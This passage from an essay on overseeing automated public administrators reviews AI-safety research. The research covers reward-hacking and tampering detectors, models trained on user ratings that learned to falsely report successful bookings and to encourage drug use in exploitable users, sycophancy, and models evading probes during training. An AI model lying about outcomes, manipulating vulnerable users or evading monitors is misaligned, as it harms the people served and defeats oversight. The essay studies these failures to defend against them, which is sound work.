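The vault comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on what they called eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has, including information that people cannot check.

Asking the model whether a problem was solved may not work. Suppose an automated hotline can predict that a tenant will say she is satisfied, that the file will show a completed repair, and that the damp will be back by March. An overseer who asks "Was the problem solved?" wants an answer based on the damp. But if developers trained the system on answers that people had checked, it may have learned to output the answer people would believe after reading the file. That answer matches the true one in every case that people can check properly, so training does not favor the true answer.

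*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for one signal inside a model of whether it assesses a solution as correct, and another of whether it predicts the solution will score well. If an overseer could read both signals reliably, they could inspect the cases where the model predicted a good score for a solution it assessed as incorrect.

Roger and colleagues suspect that detecting tampering is easier than eliciting knowledge in general, because botched attempts leave traces and forged measurements agree for a different reason than genuine ones. Three genuine readings agree because the diamond is there, while three forged ones agree because somebody made them match. The researchers call this view speculative and limit it to concrete results that show up soon, such as whether an AI running a power plant really generates electricity or just buys it in. That would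 include whether a flat is dry, but not whether a housing policy is fair.

### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that flag cases where a model's internals look different from those in a familiar setting. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses.

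In Anthropic's tests of lie detection methods, simply asking a model whether its own statement was truthful scored 0.82 on average, even though some of the models had been trained to lie. The best method, asking a model that had received extra honesty training, scored 0.88. Probes of the model's internal workings did worse than these simple approaches. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) built three families of models that keep a secret, and found several techniques that made auditors more likely to uncover it. But the researchers had to know the truth to score these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about cases where a model has information that no person has.

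Much recent work aims to detect reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the intended task. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined examples from eleven public datasets and tested six ordinary language models as detectors on about 5,000 transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 and was right more than 93 per cent of the time. Its AUROC can't be compared directly with the 0.93 on the vault, because the *RH-Detect* examples include obvious failures, while the vault score compares only programs whose measurements all look good.

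The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and missed many more of the hacks, on the two datasets where a model worked through many steps using software tools. Quan and colleagues note that these datasets differ from the others in several ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. Still, when an administrator deals with a complaint over several weeks, its work looks more like the tasks in these two datasets than those in the others.

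When tampering is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean files. The best detector flagged 3.5 per cent of the clean transcripts. If an automated administrator closed a million files a year and tampered with 1,000 of them, the same rate would produce about 35,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, only about one in 36 flagged files would be a real case.

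Training against a detector can also make it less effective. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models easily evaded the simplest probes as their answers grew longer during training, though a probe that could focus on the most informative parts of an answer remained more effective. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the detector's output became a training target.

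Other researchers plant opportunities to cheat, so they don't need a clever detector. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does it in tasks where the model types commands into a computer. For instance, the designers may hide a file containing the solution and record whether the model opens it. They then know for certain whether it cheated in that way, without relying on a fallible human or automated judge, but they don't detect kinds of cheating they didn't think of.

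An overseer of a city could similarly rent 50 flats she knows to be damp, have the residents complain, and count how many complaints are marked "resolved" while the walls are still wet. This only works if the administrator cannot tell which complaints are hers.

### When the measuring instrument is a person

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that produced misleadingly good user ratings without anyone rewriting code. The researchers trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from users, who were played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the answers that users had rated highly and away from those they had rated badly, then repeated the process with the new version.

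The booking test most closely resembles a government office. A user asks for a ticket, and the model tries to book one with a tool that returns an error. The user can't see the error, and usually gives a bad rating if the model mentions it. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, or carried on as if nothing had happened. All three responses count as pacification here, because the user still has no ticket.

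In another test the model acted as a therapist, and some users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use. The model gave sensible advice at first, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged these users because they rewarded it. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also developed harmful behaviour.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would rate harmful answers highly. Even when just 2 per cent were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The details often implied that a person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such obvious hints.

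Manipulating a small share of residents would hardly change a city's satisfaction figures. Suppose 100,000 residents use a hotline, and 2,000 of them will thank the administrator for talking them out of a valid complaint. If satisfaction among those 2,000 rises from 30 to 90 per cent and everyone else's stays at 70, overall satisfaction rises from 69.2 to 70.4 per cent. An inspector who visits 400 random cases will meet about eight of the 2,000. She would find more by also sampling cases where the resident is satisfied but the city has no record of doing any work.

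Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, any difference disappeared, presumably because the test questions rarely resembled conversations with those users. An overseer should therefore test an administrator on complaints like those it handles every day, including complaints from the people who depend on it most.

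### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy test, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have believed that the safety training had worked.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about tickets, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. That is harder to catch, because a user talked out of a trip won't turn up at the airport without a ticket. A city that forbids its hotline from marking unrepaired pipes as repaired should also check whether more callers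 are withdrawing their complaints.

The model's written reasoning was not much help either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the facts made that difficult. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it doesn't show what the model intended. But an overseer who reads an administrator's stated reasons may likewise find only concern for the citizen, even when the administrator's actions are harmful.

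No real people took part in these experiments, which is their obvious weakness. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and some of those choices were unrealistic. In one test, users who took up a harmful habit always had a good time. Williams and colleagues reply that a few such users are enough, and it is hard to believe that fewer than 2 per cent of people ever reward bad advice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the real people who assessed their answers. The experiments show that models can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit people who reward bad advice, if such people exist, but they can't show how many there are.

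### Preferences that a system can change

So far the users' ratings have been wrong in a fairly simple sense, because a person who learned that she had no ticket would withdraw her thumbs-up. It is harder to say what has gone wrong if a system changes what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), an earlier paper by Carroll and other colleagues, studies this problem.

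The usual mathematical model of AI decisions assumes a fixed reward function, which says how good each event is. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on a person's current preferences, written θ, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then be worth different amounts to the same person at different times:

*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≠ *R*<sub>θ′</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

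Here *s* is the situation before the system takes action *a*, and *s*′ is the situation afterwards. Suppose a tenant rates the harm of a leak at 10, and repairing it costs the equivalent of 5. A persuasive system can, at almost no cost, change her preferences so that she rates the harm of the same leak at only 2.

| Total cost | Repair the leak | Persuade the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences she started with | 5 | 10 |
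| By the preferences she ends up with | 5 | 2 |

A system will repair the leak if it acts on her original preferences, but will persuade her to accept the leak if it acts on her final ones. A year-end survey measures only her final preferences.

Always using the original preferences is not a good answer. Suppose a resident objects to a hostel opening on her street, then gets to know the people who live there and is glad it came. By her original preferences the city should have moved it. The city could insist that an action be good by both sets of preferences, but then it could hardly do anything that might change anybody's mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways to define what the system should aim for, and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They think such trade-offs may be unavoidable. (Path-specific objectives,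 which give a system no credit for results it gets by changing people's preferences, are one attempt to avoid them.)

For the leak, an overseer can avoid the problem by asking a plumber. For the hostel there is no plumber to ask.

### What real users have rewarded

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

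Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened its main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after positive results from trials with users. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because this was not an experiment and the company changed more than one thing at once. But the company went wrong by trusting its most favorable measurements, the users' own reactions.

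Experiments with people also support this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than answers from a model that did not flatter them, whether they read about an imagined situation or talked to the model themselves. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and thought it more honest and moral. Asking callers whether a city's hotline is trustworthy would therefore not protect the city from being misled by flattery.

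A 9 per cent difference is small, but training repeats the choice many times. If a developer keeps whichever of two versions users prefer, a small but consistent preference for flattery can lead the developer to pick the more flattering version every round.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used an automated tool to search for signs that the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

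In one of their examples, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe the place is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above trees when she doesn't really see it that way. Or she could keep her own view and ask the assistant to draft a comment to the council, but the draft could fail to express that view, so the council's record of it would be wrong.

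The study is limited because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm, and because people who click a rating button may differ from those who don't. The researchers also note that people may sincerely want to defer to somebody else. But in some conversations, users came back to say they regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, with comments like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the message was written would not have captured this regret, just as a call on the day of a repair misses damp that returns a month later.

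### From the vault to the housing office

The vault has a fairly direct equivalent in a city that wants to know whether it has dried out its damp flats.

| The vault | The housing office |
|---|---|
| The diamond is still there | The flat is dry |
| Shine, hardness and printed contents | A closed file, a contractor's invoice and a satisfied tenant |
| Trusted programs | Cases in which an overseer knows that the records are honest |
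| Mixed measurements | A closed file and a satisfied tenant, but no invoice |

The office could use the best detection method without any machine learning. An overseer would pull the files where the measurements disagree, find out what happened in each, and look for the same features in files where everything looks fine. The disagreements might cluster around one contractor, or around tenants who had a long call with the automated administrator. She would have to allow for innocent explanations, since a tenant may have fixed the damp herself, so there is no invoice. If one system writes the files, processes the invoices and rings the tenants, it can make all three agree, leaving no disagreements to study.

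But the overseer of a housing office can send a surveyor to learn the truth about a random sample of untrusted cases, an option that Roger and colleagues deliberately ruled out. The Gujarat audits needed this kind of back-check rather than probes. Where back-checks are possible, a tampering detector is mainly useful for deciding where to send the surveyor next.

Detectors would be most valuable where nobody can inspect the outcome, but that is also where a trusted set is hardest to find. To train a detector of artificial contentment, an overseer would need examples of contentment that nobody had influenced. Surveys from before the administrator arrived would not qualify, because schools, newspapers and the previous administration had already shaped those answers. She could have human clerks deal with a random group of residents and compare their satisfaction with everyone else's, but the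 comparison could show only that the two kinds of conversation have different effects, not which group was right to be content.

Trusted cases also tend to be easy. An overseer may know the truth about many cases involving street lamps but none involving refused benefits. A detector trained on the street lamp cases might do badly on the benefit cases, or even get them backwards, as some methods did with the stories about forged profits.

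Every score in the detection research depends on somebody knowing which cases were real, but many grievances have no agreed right answer. If two careful reviewers disagree about whether a planning decision wronged the neighbours, an AUROC of 0.95 only means that the detector's output usually matches the judgment of whichever reviewer supplied the labels. In such cases the overseer should publish the disagreement, because a detector's score would hide it.

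### What citizens can do that sensors cannot

Unlike a camera whose lens has been covered, a person can explain what is wrong with a measurement, for example that an official pressed her to give a good rating or that she now regrets giving one. Users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o, although its ratings had looked good. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the problem if it had treated users only as a source of ratings.

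People can also compare what they have been told. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments never met, so the one whom the model had encouraged to take drugs could not learn that it had warned others against them. But if an administrator tells forty households in one building that their damp comes from cooking with the lid off, each may believe it until they talk to their neighbours. An organised tenants' group can therefore uncover a pattern that no single file shows, especially when the administrator tells different people different things.

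Citizens can also refuse, by withholding rent, declining to answer a survey or voting somebody out, even after months of a system being used to please them. Refusal can be misguided, and organised groups may exaggerate, as Campbell expected. But people usually lose or risk something by refusing, so refusal is more informative than pressing a button with nothing at stake.

An administrator can also weaken these abilities. Unlike a thermometer, a tenant is open to persuasion. A persuasive system could convince her that her complaint is trivial, that her neighbours are happy, or that a tenants' meeting would waste her evening. Each of these beliefs would lower recorded dissatisfaction and remove a way of finding out why it had fallen. If the administrator also runs the only channel for complaints about itself, a citizen who recognises the manipulation may have nobody else to tell.

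## Protecting dissent as a constraint on government

An overseer could stop rewarding administrators for receiving few complaints, and instead require them to keep open every route by which people can object. The usual approach subtracts a penalty for dissent, which here means complaints, petitions and other objections, whether or not they are justified:

score = value of services − cost − *p* × number of complaints

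The alternative leaves dissent out of the score and limits what the administrator may do:

score = value of services − cost, choosing only among plans that keep the channels for dissent open

### A repair and a form

Suppose 40 tenants with damp flats complain to a city's housing office. Drying the flats would cost 50 (in thousands of pounds) and end all 40 complaints. For 5, the office could instead replace its phone line with a long online form that demands dated photographs and a surveyor's reading, and all 40 tenants would give up. If each complaint costs the office 2 points, the choice looks like this:

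| | Cost | Complaints left | Gain under the penalty | Allowed under the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Repair the flats | 50 | 0 | 80 − 50 = 30 | Yes |
| Introduce the form | 5 | 0 | 80 − 5 = 75 | No |

Raising the penalty for each complaint doesn't help. Both plans remove 40 complaints, so the form scores 45 higher than the other plan at any penalty. The office does nothing if the penalty is below 0.125 and does best with the form if it is above that.

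The constraint rules out the form but gives the office no reason to repair anything, because complaints no longer affect its score. The value of services therefore has to include the state of the flats, as measured by an outside surveyor. If each dry flat counts for 2, the repair gains 30 and the office should make it. If each counts for only 1, the repair loses 10 and the flats stay damp. But tenants still send their 40 complaints, and can use them to argue that the council undervalues dry flats.

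Inspectors can still use complaints to decide where to look, and councillors can read them. But no official should benefit merely because fewer complaints arrive. Beijing ranks its streets by number of requests, which a city following this approach can't do.

### Whether a constraint is only a price in disguise

An economist may object that every constraint is equivalent to some price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain when this is true. It normally holds if the quantity being minimized and the quantity being limited are both convex, meaning that the value halfway between two plans is never more than the average of their values. There is then a price, called the Lagrange multiplier, at which the best plan under the limit is also the best plan without it, though somebody still has to find that price.

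Without convexity, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same answer as the limit. One of their examples minimises cos *x*, with *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* within a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the answer is 0.8. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, and no weight *c* then leads to 0.8. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at *x* = π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at *x* = 0, which is well within the limit but raises cos *x* to 1.

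In the housing example, a charge can have the same effect as the constraint, but only if it applies to suppressing complaints. Suppose the office still pays 2 for each complaint it receives and now also pays 1.5 for each one it blocks. Using the form then gains the office only 75 − 60 = 15, so the repair, which gains 30, is better. But in another building with 40 damp flats, where repairs would cost 200, repairing would lose 120, doing nothing would gain nothing, and the form would still gain 15. The charge has to exceed 1.875 to make the form worse than doing nothing. If it is 2, the same as for a complaint received, the office never gains by blocking complaints.

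This assumes that the overseer finds every blocked complaint. If she finds only one in four, the penalty must be four times as high. A constraint also depends on detection, since a ban on obstructive forms does nothing if nobody looks for them.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated requirement is a visible change that people can contest. Residents are unlikely to notice when an official changes a penalty from 2 to 1.5 in a scoring formula, but they are more likely to notice a new rule that lets the housing office block complaints. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit softer preferences, which might include whether the office answers the phone in one minute or two.

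### Giving a system no credit for changed minds

An automated administrator could keep every channel for dissent open and still talk people out of using them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove the incentive to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their method protects "delicate state", the parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what outcome to reward. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

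A system normally gets credit for everything that follows from its action. Write *U* for the score, *a* for the action, and *Z<sub>a</sub>* for people's attitudes after that action. The ordinary score is *U*(*a*, *Z<sub>a</sub>*). A path-specific objective replaces those attitudes with the ones people would have had if the system had taken some default action *ā*:

path-specific score = *U*(*a*, *Z<sub>ā</sub>*)

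Suppose 40 of 100 tenants would be satisfied after a short factual call, and 60 after a long soothing one. If the short call is the default, the path-specific score is 40 whichever call the system makes. The long call doesn't raise the score, so the system has no incentive to spend time on it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but somebody is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The researchers score each action as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

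A system scored this way would have no incentive to make tenants give up hope. But if they gave up for some other reason, it could still take advantage by postponing repairs in the buildings where nobody objects any more, so tenants there would still need an outside inspector.

Path-specific objectives can also leave side effects. In a simulation of an article recommendation service, they slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. Simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes a little. The method is safe only if the protected variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think independently and many influences pull them in different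 directions. The second reason is weaker where a single administrator answers every call.

It is therefore reasonable to protect citizens' attitudes, but an overseer has to accept some drawbacks. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues analyse, a repair earns no credit for pleasing tenants either, so the score again needs an independent measure of damp. A true explanation earns no credit for changing a tenant's mind, so the city would have to require explanations by rule. The overseer also needs a model of what people would otherwise have thought. She can estimate this by experiment for a single phone call, but for years of conversations she also needs further assumptions.

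### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, because people are not merely means to other people's ends. He called these limits side constraints. A government that instead made respect for rights a goal, and tried to minimise total violations, might punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise hurt many people.

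Critics reply that if violating a right is so bad, it is odd to forbid one violation that would prevent five. For example, the manager of a busy hotline might want to block a campaign group so that other callers can get through. An overseer can refuse without relying on Nozick's view of persons, because the manager would be blocking the people best placed to dispute his claim that they are crowding out others. A firm rule will sometimes do worse than a well-judged exception, but here an official with an interest in fewer calls would be judging. Nozick left open whether a government may break a side constraint to avert a catastrophe.

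A government can always obey a ban on punishing complainants, since it only has to refrain from acting. But answering complaints takes staff and money, so a duty to keep a complaint hotline open can't be absolute in the same way.

### Rights of petition and bans on retaliation

The law has long treated the duty not to punish petitioners differently from the duty to respond to them. In 1688 James II prosecuted seven bishops for petitioning him, and the following year the English Bill of Rights declared that subjects may petition the king and that prosecuting them for it is illegal. The First Amendment to the American constitution also protects petitions, but in 1984 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't oblige officials to listen or respond. German courts have interpreted their constitution's right of petition to mean that an authority must examine a petition and tell the petitioner how it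 dealt with it, although it need not agree.

Retaliation is hard to prove even where the law bans it. In 1968 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a landlord may not evict a tenant for reporting housing violations, but a landlord can usually give some other reason. Many American states therefore presume that an eviction soon after a complaint is retaliation unless the landlord shows otherwise. An overseer could apply the same idea to a benefits office by checking its records. If the office stops payments to 6 per cent of the claimants who complained and 2 per cent of similar claimants who didn't, it should have to explain the difference.

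A written ban on retaliation is weak evidence that people can complain safely. China's constitution forbids officials to suppress citizens' complaints or retaliate against the people who make them, but researchers have often reported retaliation in the country's petition system.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give more detail on what a working channel should be like. Under Principle 31, grievance mechanisms outside the courts, including those run by states, should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and should help their operators learn. A company's own mechanism should also rest on dialogue with the people it serves. Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) traces these criteria to five pilot projects.

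These criteria are more useful than a general promise to listen because inspectors can check several of them. Accessibility means that the people concerned know about the channel and get help if language, cost or fear of reprisal makes it hard to use. The long form in the housing example would fail this criterion. Predictability means a known procedure with a time frame for each stage. Compatibility with human rights applies to the outcome, so an office that rejects valid claims would fail even if everyone praised how politely it treated them.

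### Sending test complaints

Operators often fall short of these standards. The UN Human Rights Office's *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims* (2020) draws on more than 100 interviews and more than 200 reports, studies and other submissions about mechanisms run by companies, industry groups and development banks. It finds that few of these mechanisms fulfil their intended role and that the remedies they offer are usually partial at best. It also describes how a company can provide a remedy directly but may be too close to the problem for people to trust it, while an independent body may have their trust but little power to put things right.

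Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, made complaints himself to learn what happens to ordinary ones, which interviews can't show. He used the whistleblowing hotlines of nearly 250 American companies to send each company four inquiries about possible misconduct, namely manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. According to ProMarket, he chose the companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized ones. He made the inquiries plausible enough to need investigation but too vague to accuse anybody falsely.

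At a fifth of the companies, he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong website. Yet more than 90 per cent of companies responded promptly, so the common suspicion that companies ignore their hotlines was exaggerated. Thirteen per cent of all the companies studied openly discouraged anonymous reports. This was more common at companies with more recent regulatory violations and at those he predicted would have weak internal controls, where anonymous reports may matter most.

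Soltes suggests that regulators and prosecutors run such tests themselves. A city's auditor could also do so cheaply. If an office loses one complaint in ten at random, the chance that 20 test complaints all get through is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), and with 50 it is about 0.5 per cent. The office must not be able to recognise the test complaints, and they should vary in language, time of day and subject, because a hotline may handle complaints about potholes well but lose every complaint about its own staff.

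Test complaints mainly measure what share of the complaints people make are recorded. They do not show whether frightened people would dare to complain, because an auditor who invents a complaint has no benefits to lose.

They also don't show whether anybody acts on a genuine complaint. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, an American security company, who found that at least seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. The company had recorded the calls but not investigated them properly. The theft cost it more than $100,000, but investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

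### Open channels that nobody answers

Critics could reasonably say that an open channel of this kind is worse than none, because people spend time on it and officials can point to it as proof that they listen. The official commentary on Principle 31 warns that a badly designed mechanism can add to people's sense of grievance. As in Trucco's model, people who expect no repair stop writing, so complaints to a neglected channel gradually decline even though it remains open.

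The constraint should therefore require someone with the power to change the outcome to give a decision, with reasons, by a deadline. This makes people harder to ignore but doesn't guarantee redress, especially now that software can write a considerate refusal in seconds. An outside reviewer still has to reopen a random sample of refusals, and the score has to depend on the condition of the flats. The open channel mainly prevents the office from hiding its failures, and it lets people raise problems that nobody thought to measure.

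### Vexatious complaints and limited staff

Some complainants send the same letter every week or demand things that no office could provide. British freedom-of-information law lets public bodies refuse vexatious and repeated requests, and the regulator tells them to consider a request's burden, motive and value. Burden and repetition are fairly easy to document, but officials may suspect the motives of anybody who criticises them. The office should therefore keep the first version of every complaint, publish how many it refuses, and have an outsider review a sample of the refusals.

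Chatbots have made this problem harder by letting people write long, legalistic complaints with little effort. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the head of an association of council lawyers in Britain as saying that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and most are now around ten times that. If an official reads two pages in four minutes, a council that gets 3,000 complaints a year would once have needed 200 hours to read them. It would now need 2,000, which is more than one full-time job, and councils get no extra money when complaints rise.

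Some of the pages AI adds to complaints are worthless. In The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*, South Africa's chief financial ombud says that many complaints cite invented court cases, which her staff still have to look up. But officials would be wrong to assume that AI-written complaints are unfounded. At Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales, complaints about social services that reached an independent investigator rose from 4 to 20 in a year, and the council thought AI tools were partly responsible. Lewis's *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* reports that the council upheld at least part of 14 of the 19 complaints with a reported outcome. The numbers are small, and nobody reported which complainants had used AI.

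AI's share of the wider increase is uncertain. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but he calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial. Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan looked for public services that AI-assisted requests had strained, and found 84 cases in 11 countries. They included a case only if the affected body or another credible observer blamed AI, so their list can't show how much AI contributed. It is more informative about how governments responded. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that in 17 per cent of the cases governments added fees, identity checks, limits on each claimant or similar barriers.

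Such barriers are another example of the obstructive form, although the reason for them is respectable. Schmitz and colleagues warn that they deter poorer people and those less used to computers more than others. But a short complaint form that asks "What would put this right?" could save everybody time, because many AI-written letters to employers leave out what the writer wants, according to one adviser.

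An overseer can test whether a new form helps or obstructs complaints. Suppose surveyors find 2,000 damp flats, and the city randomly gives half the tenants the old phone line and half the new form. If 300 complain by phone and 290 by form, the form probably does little harm. If only 120 complain by form, it is blocking complaints, even if it saves officials reading time.

Even good forms won't remove the shortage of staff. *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* (Haines) reports that the public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, 10 per cent more than the year before. She told the Welsh parliament in October 2025 that her office had reached capacity, and staff were putting new cases in a queue. A queue is usually better than a barrier such as a fee, because everyone in it stays on the record. An overloaded office can record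 every complaint, take the urgent ones first, choose among the rest by lot and publish how many are waiting. It can then use the length of the queue to argue for a bigger budget, an argument it would lose if a fee had driven people away.

Investigators also shouldn't spend all their time on complaints. The Welsh ombudsman can investigate without a complaint, and she was considering an inquiry into damp and mould in social housing. Such inquiries can reach tenants who would never write to her, with or without a chatbot.

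### Fabricated dissent

A city that protects complaints may also attract false ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student opposed to repeal had sent about 7.7 million under invented names.

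Ryan Singel of Stanford examined the roughly 800,000 comments that did not come from form letters and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. In 2017, an original letter was useful evidence that a real person cared enough to write, because writing one took time. It is much weaker evidence now that a chatbot can write thousands of different letters.

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator usually gets at most a handful of comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. Its staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three said they knew nothing about the messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board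 rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written the emails and that the three people might have forgotten sending them.

Five answers are far too few to estimate how many senders would disown their messages. Even if the five were typical, the share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. With 200 answers, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points, although people who didn't answer might still differ from those who did. It is also unclear from the regulator's records whether the emails changed the vote. One board member said she opposed the rules because they would raise the price of household appliances.

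A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, describes emails opposing clean-air rules that were sent in the names of ten residents, who denied sending them. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the campaign group later claimed victory when officials recommended delaying the rules.

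These cases are wrong because they use people's names without their consent, whether or not a machine wrote the words. A resident who asks a chatbot to put her complaint into good English is still making her own complaint. The British information regulator takes the same view of AI-drafted requests for information.

Fabricated dissent is a serious problem if an overseer marks departments down for complaints, because a rival contractor could ruin a department's score by inventing a thousand of them. If protecting dissent is a constraint instead, fake complaints don't affect the score, though they still waste staff time and can mislead anyone who treats them as votes. Complaints are better evidence of what may be wrong than of how many people think so. If 20,000 emails say a fee will hurt poor households, the regulator can check household bills. To find out how many residents oppose the fee,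 it should survey a random sample of them. It should also contact a random sample of the senders before the vote to check that the emails are genuine.

Identity checks would stop many forgeries, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend linking the most exposed services to digital identity. But a tenant who fears her landlord has good reason to withhold her name. An outside body could confirm that she lives in the building, then pass on her complaint without identifying her. Inspectors could visit every flat on her staircase so the landlord wouldn't learn who had complained. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can't stay anonymous to the office that has to correct the decision, so she depends on the ban on retaliation.
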